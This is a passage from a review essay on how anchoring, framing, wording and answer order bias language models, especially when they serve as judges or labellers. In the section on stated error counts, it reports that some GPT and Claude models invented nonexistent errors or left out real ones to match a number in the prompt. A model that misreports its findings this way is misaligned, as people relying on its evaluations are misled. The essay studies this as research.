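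If an anchor only weakened a model's preferred answer, the estimate would tend to move the same way after a high anchor as after a low one. Copying is harder to rule out, because it moves the estimate toward the anchor, as anchoring does. It can also explain the confidence result, since the same boost to the anchor's odds shifts less probability when the model is confident of another answer. The circuits that Owusu and colleagues found could involve copying. Although their models answered with a letter, they could have matched the slot-machine number to an option and favored its letter.

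### How to tell copying from a gradual shift

Copying the anchor and shifting gradually toward it can produce the same average estimate, but they affect the other answers differently. In this invented example, the anchor is 65.

| Answer | No anchor | Copying | Gradual shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 35 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 45 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 65 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
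| Average estimate | 33 | 39.4 | 39.4 |

If the model only copies the anchor, the probabilities of the other answers shrink in proportion, so 25 remains five-thirds as likely as 35. In a gradual shift, 35 and 45 become more likely relative to 25. Owusu and Feldman could check which happens using the nine probabilities they calculated for each question, but they report only the overall size and direction of the shift. The comparison should leave out answers that look like the anchor, because a model that splits numbers into digits might copy just the 6 in 65 and also make 60 more likely.

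Another test would leave the anchor off the list of possible answers. If the slot machine stops on 70 and the options are 25, 35, 45 and 55, the model can't choose 70, so a shift toward 55 would be hard to explain as copying.

The most direct test would be to find the attention heads that copy irrelevant numbers and switch them off. If high and low anchors still moved the model's answers in opposite directions, copying by those heads couldn't be the whole explanation. Niu and colleagues and Kukreja and colleagues have developed tools for this kind of experiment, but they tested distracting text, not numerical anchors.

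## Framing, wording and answer order in people and models

A model can copy a number in its prompt, but a change in wording or answer order usually gives it nothing to copy, so such changes show whether context affects models in other ways. Researchers have studied these effects in people for decades and can compare models with people. The results for framing conflict. Some studies find that it affects models as it affects people, while others find no resemblance or even the opposite effect.

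### How framing and wording affect people

The best-known framing experiment comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Participants read that a disease outbreak would probably kill 600 people, and chose between two programs. In one version, the first program would save 200 people, and the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Here, 72% chose the first program. In the other version, 400 people would die under the first program, and the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the first program in this version.

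Saving 200 people out of 600 means that 400 die, so the two versions describe the same programs. The wording changed the share of people who chose the certain outcome by 50 percentage points. The usual explanation is that people avoid risks when they think about gains and accept them when they think about losses. The Many Labs project by Klein and colleagues also found the effect, with a Cohen's d about half as large.

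David Mandel has objected that readers may interpret the two versions differently. "200 people will be saved" can mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" can mean at least 400. Someone who reads them that way has a good reason to prefer the certain program in the first version but not in the second. Anchoring experiments have a similar problem when participants treat the anchor as a hint.

Wording also affects answers to opinion polls. In an experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941, 62% of Americans said the United States should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them. People also tend to agree with statements they are given, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found in the 1970s that about 60% of people agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions. In a similar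 group given the opposite statement, about 57% agreed that social conditions were more to blame. If the groups were alike, at least 17% of people would have agreed with both statements.

On written questionnaires, people tend to favor answers near the top of the list. When an interviewer reads the answers aloud, people often favor the last ones, which are easier to remember.

### Survey wording in nine older models

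In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested these survey effects on nine models from the generation of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. They took multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys and changed them in five ways known to affect people. For example, they reversed the options, added "don't know", or turned a neutral question into one that began "Wouldn't you agree". They also introduced three kinds of misspelling that should not affect people, such as "yeans" for "years". The original and changed questions formed 2,578 pairs, and each model answered both questions in each pair 50 times.

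A model that responds like a person should change its answers in the expected direction after the first kind of change and ignore the second. None of the nine models did so consistently. Llama 2 70B came closest, but misspellings still significantly affected its answers in three of the five groups of questions.

Training on people's ratings seems to have made the models less human-like in this respect. The chat versions of Llama 2 reacted less than the base versions to changes that affect people, especially changes in wording, but more to misspellings. The chat version shifted more in 21 of the 27 comparisons where misspellings significantly affected both versions.

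The misspellings are a useful control. If a model changes its answers when "forbid" replaces "allow", it may be responding as people do, or it may be unstable. A similar shift after a typing error points to instability.

The human side of the comparison is weaker. Tjuatja and colleagues didn't ask people the changed questions, so they could compare only the direction of each effect with earlier research. The research they cite on misspellings concerns how people recognize words, not how they answer surveys. Some of the changes also altered the meaning of the question. One version describes voting as a privilege that the state can limit for adults who don't meet certain requirements, and the other describes it as a fundamental right that should not be forbidden in any way. Someone could reject both statements without contradicting themselves.

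The results on answer order have an additional problem. The paper's formula is:

order score = choices of an option in last place − choices of the same option in first place

A preference for the first option gives a negative score. The paper treats positive scores as human-like, yet it cites evidence that people prefer options at the top. Either the formula contains a misprint or the test treats the wrong direction as human-like.

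### A benchmark that finds human-like framing

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* tested 20 models from about the same period and reached a very different conclusion. It tested for 30 biases with 30,000 pairs of questions about management decisions. GPT-4o produced the questions by filling in templates that the researchers had written. The framing test is closer to the choice between "80% lean" and "20% fat" beef than to the disease problem. For instance, a manager might read that 85% of customers are satisfied, or that 15% are dissatisfied, and then rate the company's performance from 1 to 7.

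For most of the tests, the score is:

bias score = k × (control answer − treatment answer) ÷ the larger of the two answers

Here k is 1 or −1, depending on the order of the options. A positive score means the answers differ in the direction expected of people. In the framing test, the control is the positive description. A model that rates the positive description 6 and the negative one 4 therefore scores (6 − 4) ÷ 6 = 0.33.

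The average framing score was 0.41, slightly above the 0.39 for anchoring. All 20 models had positive framing scores, ranging from 0.10 for the smallest Llama to 0.55 for the largest. A program that picked answers at random scored 0.01. On average, the models strongly reversed only two of the 30 biases, both because they chose change where people tend to stick with what they have.

No people took these tests, so the benchmark can't show whether people would score higher or lower than 0.41. It does show that positive descriptions led to better ratings, as they do in people. This doesn't conflict with the results of Tjuatja and colleagues, because rating a company after reading good news is a different task from choosing between "forbid" and "not allow".

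### Saying no to both sides of a moral dilemma

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave people and models the same dilemmas in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. In the first of four studies, a representative sample of 285 Americans and several models responded to 22 situations, including whether to help someone die or to break a moral rule for the greater good. In the moral dilemmas, the models recommended doing nothing more often than people did, a preference called omission bias.

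The second study, with 474 people, also found that most models leaned toward "no" whether "yes" meant acting or not acting, so rewording the question could reverse their advice. People showed no such bias. A third study, with 491 people, found the same pattern in everyday dilemmas from Reddit, such as conflicts between roommates.

The paper's title fits the omission bias better than the yes–no bias. People have an omission bias, and the models had a stronger one, but people didn't show a yes–no bias that the models could have amplified.

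In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without chatbot training. According to Dolan's (2025) news report, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the chat version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases, while the base version and a version trained on data from psychology experiments showed neither. Chatbot training is therefore the likely cause in Llama, though other companies train their models differently.

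Labels can matter as much as wording. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could strongly affect models' moral answers. They concluded that earlier claims about how well models' moral judgments match people's could not be upheld.

### Separating a model's opinion from its habits

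A model might answer "no" both when asked whether it approves of an action and when asked whether it opposes the action. It may favor the word "no", favor the option printed last, or be reluctant to affirm anything, whichever word it has to use. Comparing the two answers can't distinguish these explanations.

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Haonan Huang (2026) varied each factor separately. The experiment used 20 dilemmas, nearly all worded as in earlier research by Cheung and colleagues. Ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered them in 1.35 million calls, covering 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The main analysis covers 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the two about a vet.

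The simplest version crosses two questions ("Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?") with two printed orders ("yes or no" and "no or yes"). This invented example shows how often a model's answer supports the action:

| Question | "Yes" printed first | "No" printed first |
|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? ("yes" supports the action) | 40% | 50% |
| Do you oppose? ("no" supports the action) | 80% | 70% |
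| Gap (approve − oppose) | −40 points | −20 points |

When "yes" comes first, the model says "no" 60% of the time to the first question and 80% of the time to the second. On average, 60% of its answers support the action, although mostly saying "no" to both questions makes it seem neither to approve nor to oppose. Across the four versions, each word and each position supports the action equally often, so their effects cancel out and the 60% is an estimate of the model's opinion, or stance.

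The two gaps show how strongly the word and the position affect the answers:

position effect = (gap with "yes" first − gap with "no" first) ÷ 2 = (−40 + 20) ÷ 2 = −10 points

word effect = (gap with "yes" first + gap with "no" first) ÷ 2 = (−40 − 20) ÷ 2 = −30 points

The negative signs mean the model is biased toward the last option and toward the word "no". Someone who asked only "Do you approve?" with "yes" first would find 40% support and wrongly conclude that the model is mostly against the action.

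Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest gap when "yes" came first, at −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the position for −0.21. Claude Haiku 4.5's gap of −0.74 split more evenly, with −0.40 from the word and −0.33 from the position. Much of the apparent reluctance to approve or oppose therefore came from the wording and order of the answers.

To test for a tendency to affirm, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with letters. In half the prompts "A" stood for yes and "B" for no, and in the other half the letters were swapped. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had shown almost no word effect with ordinary yes-or-no answers (−0.03). With letters, it leaned toward the affirmative answer by 0.42, whichever letter stood for it. Luna may have a tendency to affirm and a tendency against the word "yes" that cancel out in ordinary questions. Alternatively, the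 lettered format may create a tendency to affirm that ordinary questions don't.

Luna's 0.42 preference for affirming also depends on how the opposite question is worded. The main experiment changed only one word, from "approve" to "oppose". When Huang instead reworded the whole question around the opposite action, the preference fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, and could have been zero. It is therefore too early to conclude that Luna generally tends to answer yes.

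### Why easy dilemmas hide the bias

The choice of dilemmas also affects the result. Huang measured each model's stance separately, with ratings on numerical scales, and found that yes–no bias was largest on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided. A formula describes this:

chance of supporting the action = logistic((stance ± m) ÷ s)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The stance runs from −1 to 1, m is how far the wording pushes the model, and s is how gradually its answers change as its stance changes. Suppose m and s are both 0.1. If the stance is 0, the chance of supporting the action is 73% with one wording and 27% with the other. If the stance is 0.8, the chance is above 99.9% with either wording, so the same m has almost no effect on the answer.

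A model can therefore look resistant because it strongly favors one side of the dilemmas in the test, much as a model that can already answer a question correctly can look resistant to anchors. GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still barely responded to the answer word, which is good evidence of resistance. Gemini 3 Flash also showed little overall bias, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and its preferences for "no" and for the first option partly canceled each other out.

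Researchers can avoid the bias by not asking for a yes or no. Huang asked models to state their decision in their own words and had other models classify the replies. About 97.5% of replies made a clear choice, and two families of model judges agreed on 99.3% of the classifications. The results correlated strongly with the numerical ratings (median 0.87).

This work describes the models in detail but adds no new comparison with people. Huang did not give people the crossed questions, so people's remaining sensitivity to wording may or may not have the same components as the models'.

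### A signed score and a reversed framing effect

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) reports that framing affects models in the opposite direction from people. The experiment used 30 short scenarios from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, five for each of six biases. Seven models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families answered the control and treatment versions ten times each at every reasoning setting, for a total of 12,350 calls.

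Kraishan's score keeps track of direction:

signed bias score = k × (average treatment answer − average control answer) ÷ (number of options − 1)

A positive score should mean that the treatment moved answers in the direction it would move people's. If a model moves from option 5 to option 7 on an 11-option scale and k is 1, it scores 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. If it moves from option 5 to option 3 instead, it scores −0.2. Without the sign, both moves would score 0.2.

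Anchoring was the only bias that appeared in the human direction. Its average score was 0.163, so an anchor moved answers by about 16% of the scale, and the average was positive in every model. Framing scored −0.336, a shift of about two steps on a seven-point scale, and was negative in every model. Kraishan suggests that training on human preferences may have made models overcorrect for framing.

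The reversal may instead come from the formula. The benchmark subtracts the treatment answer from the control answer, while Kraishan subtracts control from treatment. Both then multiply by k, and Kraishan's paper describes using the benchmark's k "as specified". A model that gives human-like answers, rating the positive description 6 and the negative one 4, would score +0.33 on the benchmark but (4 − 6) ÷ 6 = −0.33 on Kraishan's scale.

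The other results are consistent with a sign error. The table compares the average scores from the two studies.

| Bias | Benchmark, 20 models | Kraishan, seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.39 | +0.163 |
| Framing | +0.41 | −0.336 |
| Loss aversion (losses weigh more than gains) | +0.33 | −0.586 |
| Confirmation bias (discounting contrary evidence) | +0.15 | −0.139 |
| Availability (recent examples seem more likely) | +0.11 | −0.035 |
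| Escalation (sticking with one's own bad decision) | +0.07 | −0.070 |

Five of the six biases change sign, and three of those stay about the same size. The two scores have different denominators, so their sizes are only roughly comparable. Newer models could have changed on all five biases, but an unadjusted k would produce much the same pattern without any change in the models.

Anchoring may have kept its sign because the direction of an anchoring effect depends on whether the anchor is above or below the control answer. The benchmark's full formula can allow for this by measuring how far each answer is from a reference value. Kraishan's formula has no reference value, so the direction has to come from k. The positive score agrees with most other research on anchoring but is still worth checking against the anchors themselves.

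Kraishan has released the data and code, so other researchers can look at the models' answers to settle whether the reversals are real. If framing is really reversed, the models must have given better ratings after the negative descriptions. If loss aversion is reversed, they must have preferred a gamble with a higher average payoff to a guaranteed gain. Until someone checks this, the reversals are weak evidence that models differ from people.

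Even with the correct sign, five scenarios per bias is a very small sample. Repeated calls make the score for each scenario more precise but give no information about other scenarios. Kraishan correctly treats the scenario as the unit of analysis. With five scenarios, an average must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero to be significant, compared with about 2 in a large sample. After correction for testing several biases, only anchoring and framing were significant. Loss aversion had the largest average, but results varied so much across its five scenarios that the 95% interval ran from −0.914 to 0.031.

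### Longer reasoning and restating the anchor

Kraishan's experiment was designed mainly to test whether reasoning reduces bias. Psychologists often attribute biases to quick, intuitive thinking that slower thinking can correct. If the same applied to models, their bias scores should move toward zero as they reason longer.

Ignoring the direction of the bias, reasoning models' bias scores were 0.031 higher than those of matched models without reasoning, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.074. No model's bias fell reliably as it used more reasoning tokens. A sign error in the formula wouldn't affect these results, because they use only the size of each score. But it would change the interpretation of another finding, that the signed scores of Claude and GPT-5.1 became slightly more negative with more reasoning. Kraishan interprets this as moving further from the human direction, but with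 the opposite sign it would mean moving toward it.

Ignoring the sign also has a drawback, because random variation then counts as bias, as it did in the stray-number tests on SynAnchors. If reasoning made a model's answers more variable, the added variation could hide a real reduction in bias.

The experiment also tested less reasoning than its settings suggest. The limits were 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, but Claude used an average of only 437 to 620. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit, because the service converted all three into the same effort level. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit, and their reasoning could not be turned off. The results therefore apply to fairly short reasoning, and are weak evidence about models that reason for many thousands of tokens.

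Huang found a similar mismatch. At the low-effort setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of calls. But when models did reason at length, some of the largest yes–no biases shrank. Sonnet 4.5's gap moved 0.70 closer to zero. Luna's preference for affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.22, an improvement not visible in its overall gap, which stayed at about −0.08.

Reasoning may reduce bias from the form of an answer more than bias from the content of a question. A model can first decide whether it supports an action, then choose the word that expresses that decision. But an anchor or a positive description is part of the material it reasons about, so further reasoning may only build on it. This would explain why Huang found a benefit from reasoning and Kraishan did not, although neither tested the idea directly. It doesn't easily fit the results in *The Bias is in the Details*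 (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025). According to Kraishan's summary, two reasoning models were less affected by framing than other models but showed no comparable advantage on other biases.

Kraishan also told models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios and in five of the seven models. The average reduction was only 0.015, or about 9% of the original effect, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The instruction also made the models write something before they answered, which could have helped by itself. Asking them to restate some other part of the prompt would test this.

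### Why the verdicts differ

Researchers use "framing" for several different changes, and compare the results with different kinds of human evidence.

| Study | What changed | Human evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tjuatja and colleagues | Survey wording, options and spelling | Directions from earlier research |
| *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* | Positive or negative description | Directions from earlier research |
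| Cheung and colleagues | Whether "yes" meant acting | New answers to the same dilemmas |
| Huang | Verb, printed order and labels | Earlier choice rates, for context only |
| Kraishan | Positive or negative description | Directions from earlier research |

These changes all differ from the one in the disease problem, where the choice is between a certain and a risky outcome. A model could rate a company higher after a positive description, as people do, and still choose the same disease program in both versions. It could also answer "no" to every question about a moral dilemma. A single verdict on whether framing affects models as it affects people would hide these differences.

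The standard of comparison also matters, because an effect can go in the same direction in people and models but differ in size. Only Cheung and colleagues collected new answers from people, and they found that people and models differed in how sensitive they were to the answer word.

Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky (2025), in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, also gave people and models the same material, and found more similarity between them. They took 1,000 clearly positive or negative statements from Amazon reviews and had GPT-4 add a clause with the opposite sentiment. Five Mechanical Turk workers and eleven models then judged whether each result was positive or negative overall. Every model's judgments had a correlation of at least 0.52 with people's. People and most models were also more likely to change their judgment when a positive clause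 followed a negative statement than the other way round.

However, these clauses often add facts. A reviewer who praises a product's price and then says its quality is poor has given a good reason to change the verdict. The experiment therefore shows that people and models often weigh mixed reviews similarly, not that they respond similarly when the same facts are worded differently. A correlation also doesn't show that the shifts were equally large. A model that changed its verdict half as often as people could still correlate highly with them if it did so on the same reviews.

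Familiar questions raise another difficulty, since a model may have read about the disease problem and its results many times in training. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) avoids this by testing five models on newly written choices between gains and losses. *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* instead looks for human effects that are missing in models. In choices between money now and money later, models became more patient when the amounts were larger, as people do. But they did not show the decimal effect, another human bias, and their preference for earlier money followed a different curve from people's. If the models had only been repeating published findings, they should have reproduced these as well.

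## Anchoring when language models do the labelling and scoring

Language models now do much of the rating that researchers and companies used to give to crowd workers. The prompt for a model judge (a model that scores or labels texts in place of a person) may include an earlier score, other items from the same batch, or the number of errors to expect. Any of these could anchor the model's ratings, as similar information does for crowd workers.

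### Earlier scores

In some systems, a judge scores a draft and sends it back for revision if the score is too low. If the old score is still in the prompt when the judge sees the revised draft, the new score may move toward it. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested this on 20 texts, five each from summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. GPT-5.2 had written them to be "competent but not exceptional". The judges scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, after one of three prompts:

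- The plain prompt contained the task, the text and the scoring criteria.
- The revision prompt added that the text was a revision.
- The prior-score prompt also gave the number of the attempt and a "prior score", which was really a random number below 4.

Eight models judged every text 100 times with each prompt at each of four temperatures. Of these 192,000 attempted evaluations, 185,271 produced a usable score. The table compares the prior-score prompt with the plain one.

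| Model | Change in score (95% interval) | Cohen's d | Change in pass rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 (−1.14 to −0.25) | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 (−0.46 to −0.36) | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 (−0.33 to −0.22) | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 (−0.30 to −0.21) | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 (−0.32 to −0.15) | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 (−0.13 to 0.00) | −0.18 | −5.7 |
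| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 (−0.05 to 0.00) | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.04) | −0.02 | +4.2 |

Scores fell reliably for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, although the drops for Gemma and Llama-3.3-70B were tiny. Claude's scores fell most, but the drop varied a lot from text to text, so its interval is wide. Llama-3.2-3B's scores fell by only about a third as much as Claude's, but it has the largest Cohen's d because its scores varied less to begin with. Scores for code reviews fell by only 0.05 points on average, compared with about 0.3 for the other kinds of text.

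The prior scores were random, but the judges weren't told that. A prior score below the pass mark implies that an earlier draft failed, so a judge might reasonably be more critical of the revision. The experiment had no prior scores above 4, so it can't show whether a high prior score would raise the new one. The prior-score prompt also added an attempt number, so Kapetanovic and colleagues don't attribute the whole drop to the prior score.

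### Whether the size of the number matters

In ordinary anchoring, a prior score of 3.9 should lead to a higher new score than a prior score of 1. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on one piece of creative writing and found that the presence of a prior score mattered much more than its size, which they call a threshold-like response. The model's average score was 5.00 with the plain prompt, 4.80 with the revision prompt and 4.36 with a prior score. The probability that its score began with a 4 instead of a 5 rose from 7% to almost 100%, whether the prior score was 1, 2, 3 or 3.9. Llama-3.2-3B showed a weaker version of the pattern, and two larger Llama models barely reacted.

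However, the first digit is a crude measure, because every score from 4.0 to 4.9 begins with a 4. A higher prior score could have raised GPT-4.1's score from 4.2 to 4.6 without changing that probability. On a summary that Kapetanovic and colleagues used to test remedies, each extra point in the prior score raised GPT-4.1's score by 0.27, which is equivalent to an anchoring index of 0.27. The threshold pattern therefore doesn't hold even for every text that GPT-4.1 judged.

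The two remedies were an instruction to assess each criterion step by step and a warning to disregard prior scores and revision information.

| Instruction | Plain prompt | With a prior score | Drop | Effect of one extra point in the prior score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | 0.43 | +0.27 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.46 | 3.83 | 0.63 | +0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | 0.46 | −0.01 |

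Neither remedy reduced the drop, though the warning did stop the size of the prior score from mattering. This suggests that GPT-4.1's score moved toward the prior score and also fell because the prompt described the text as a revision of something that had failed. The warning may have removed only the first effect. This reading is tentative because it rests on one model and one text.

### Wrong labels in a compliance system

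Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 messages from a company's compliance system, which people had labeled as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier had labeled 219 of them correctly and 222 incorrectly. GPT-4.1 labeled them again, with or without an earlier label in the prompt.

For the 222 messages that the classifier got wrong, the earlier label was the classifier's wrong answer. GPT-4.1 labeled 48 of these messages correctly without the earlier label, but only 25 with it. For the other 219 messages, the researchers made up a wrong label. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these fell from 76% without the made-up label to 68% with it, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of the 167 messages that it had labeled correctly without one.

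The warning worked better here than on the summary. With the warning, GPT-4.1 labeled 74% of the 219 messages correctly whether or not it saw a wrong label. Step-by-step reasoning did not clearly help.

These results show that an earlier label can defeat the purpose of a second check, but they probably overstate the damage to accuracy. Every label given to GPT-4.1 was wrong, whereas in practice about half of the classifier's labels were right. Without earlier labels, GPT-4.1 labeled 215 of the 441 messages correctly, slightly fewer than the classifier, so on these messages there was no good reason to prefer its labels to the classifier's.

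### Other items in the same batch

Language model judges often score several items in one prompt to save money. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* tested whether the first items in a batch affect the scores of later ones, as they did for the human assessors in Scholer's experiment on threshold priming. It used passages with official relevance grades from 0 to 3 for ten search queries. Each batch began either with passages graded 0 or with passages graded 3, and ended with passages graded 2 that were the same in both versions. Each query had 20 trials.

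The table shows how much higher the closing passages scored after an irrelevant opening than after a highly relevant one, averaged over the ten queries.

| Model | Four opening and four closing passages | Eight opening and eight closing passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.39 | −0.05 |

Most of these differences are contrast effects, as in Scholer's experiment. GPT-4's difference after four opening passages was about twice the 0.3 points that Scholer found after 20 documents, also on a four-point scale. Llama 2 70B was less consistent. In the longer batches, it scored the closing passages significantly higher after a relevant opening on five queries and significantly lower on two.

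The similarity to people may be partly superficial. Scholer's assessors worked through their documents in sequence, whereas a model reads the whole batch before it writes any scores. It may be grading the passages relative to each other, which would also produce contrast. Every batch in the experiment had an opening, so the results can't show whether good openings lowered the scores or bad ones raised them.

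In *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 49 queries with GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models. They also told the models to imitate people with particular personalities, and counted in how many of eight combinations of batch length and relevance this reduced the effect. High agreeableness reduced it in all eight for both Llama models but in none for GPT-3.5. In the smaller Llama, high neuroticism reduced it in all eight and low neuroticism in six, so the specific personality may not have mattered. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the scores became more accurate, and less priming doesn't guarantee that they did, because a model that gave every passage the same score would show no priming.

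Batches still cause problems for newer scoring programs. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, trained five scorers that were almost equally good at ranking search results. They then shuffled the same documents and checked which ones scored above a cutoff. Depending on the scorer, the overlap between the selected sets averaged 0.66 to 0.84, where 1 means identical sets. Shuffling could also change which documents shared a prompt, so the overlap reflects both a document's position and the other documents in its prompt. It doesn't show whether scores moved toward or away from those of nearby documents.

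### A stated number of errors

Some prompts tell a judge how many errors to expect. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, tested the effect with ErrorBench, a set of 123 passages from essays by learners of English. A human annotator had found three to seven grammatical errors in each passage. One prompt asked whether the passage had any errors, and another said that it did. The other three said that it contained "exactly" a certain number and asked the model to find them all. That number was either correct, two too high or two too low.

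The high and low numbers differed by four. Dividing the change in a model's count by four gives its anchoring index, calculated from means.

| Model | Change in reported errors | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.74 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.61 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.54 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.29 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.14 | 0.04 |

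The GPT and Claude models sometimes invented errors or left out ones they had found to match the number in the prompt. Given no number, GPT-4o found one of the four errors in one passage. When the prompt gave the number as six, it listed the same error and five false ones, including four nonexistent extra spaces. In another passage, Claude Haiku 4.5 listed 11 errors when given no number but only two when the prompt gave the number as two.

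The models may have reached an index of 0.9 because they followed the prompt, not because they were very strongly anchored. "This text contains exactly six errors. Find them all" is close to an order to list six. A person given this instruction by an employer might also list six while privately believing there were only four, so their answer would be weak evidence of their own estimate.

The pattern of answers fits obedience better than gradual adjustment. The GPT and Claude models repeated the high number exactly in 93% to 100% of cases. Without a number, GPT-5.4 reported an average of 7.3 errors too many. If it had adjusted from a stated number that was two too high toward its own estimate, its answers should have fallen between the two. Instead, it repeated the stated number for all 123 passages. It followed the low number less strictly, reporting an average of 0.7 errors more than stated,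 which leaves room for some adjustment. But exact repetition could also come from copying, and Yang acknowledges that the experiment doesn't separate anchoring, imitation and obedience. Telling the models that a random generator had produced the number would remove most of the reason to obey it.

The Gemini results don't clearly show resistance to anchoring. Both models reported two to three errors too few whatever the prompt said, so they may just tend to list few errors. The limit of 800 output tokens may also have cut some answers short if the models' hidden reasoning counted towards it.

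Telling a model how many errors to expect can make it look better at proofreading than it is. One common score compares only the number of errors reported with the true number. When the prompt gave the true number, GPT-5.4's score on this measure rose from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for identifying the actual errors stayed at about 0.20. Labels suggested to crowd workers inflate a model's measured accuracy in a similar way. Yang notes that a 2024 competition on correcting clinical notes told its GPT-4 baseline that each note contained one error or none.

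### Swapping the order of two answers

Many language model judges choose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, so an answer's position can affect the result. Thomas and colleagues found a similar effect in people, who showed a left-side bias when comparing search pages.

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, had twelve models compare 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, then swapped the order and asked again. On average, the models chose whichever answer came first both times in 15% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 4%. They kept the same verdict in 65% of comparisons, ranging from 31% for Qwen2.5-7B to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.

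A judge can be sensitive to order without favoring either position overall. DeepSeek-V3 had almost no average preference for first or second place, but it still changed its verdict in 22% of comparisons when the order was swapped. Reporting only the average preference would hide this sensitivity.

Mikhailov and colleagues let judges declare a tie, so they don't have to choose by position when two answers are equally good. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges that had to pick a winner between two summaries chose the same position in both orders in 24% to 53% of cases.

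Newer models generally show less position bias, but studies disagree on whether they have overcome it. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how far the share of wins for one position differs from 50%. The difference ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, and was at least 5 points for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2. By contrast, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias in any of the 2026 language models it tested. The choice of questions may explain some of the disagreement, because position is likely to matter less when a judge clearly prefers one answer.

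Order can matter even when a judge scores a single text, because the prompt usually lists the possible scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) rotated this list so that each score appeared equally often in each of five positions. A judge with no position bias would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 28% of the time, and Gemma-3-27B chose the last 31% of the time. Across the six models tested, reordering the list changed which answer scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts.

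### Scoring several qualities together

When a language model scores several qualities of a text in one reply, its earlier scores can influence the later ones. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score summaries for coherence and then for consistency with the source. The two scores correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.32 for human experts. Stureborg and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, but GPT-4 may instead have formed one general impression and used it for both scores, which psychologists call a halo effect.

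Changing the order of the questions is a better test, since a general impression should affect a score wherever that score comes in the order. GPT-3.5's coherence scores correlated with the experts' at 0.40 when coherence came first and 0.37 when it came last of four. The difference is compatible with anchoring, but small.

Scoring each quality in a separate prompt would prevent one score from anchoring another, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate prompts for its main results partly for this reason. Tests of whether this improves accuracy have had mixed results. GPT-4o did better with separate prompts in *Multi-Crit* (2025). In the experiment by Mikhailov and colleagues, separate prompts made almost no difference when the judges gave only verdicts. When the judges also had to explain their verdicts, separate prompts reduced agreement with people for all twelve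 models, by an average of 3 points out of 100.

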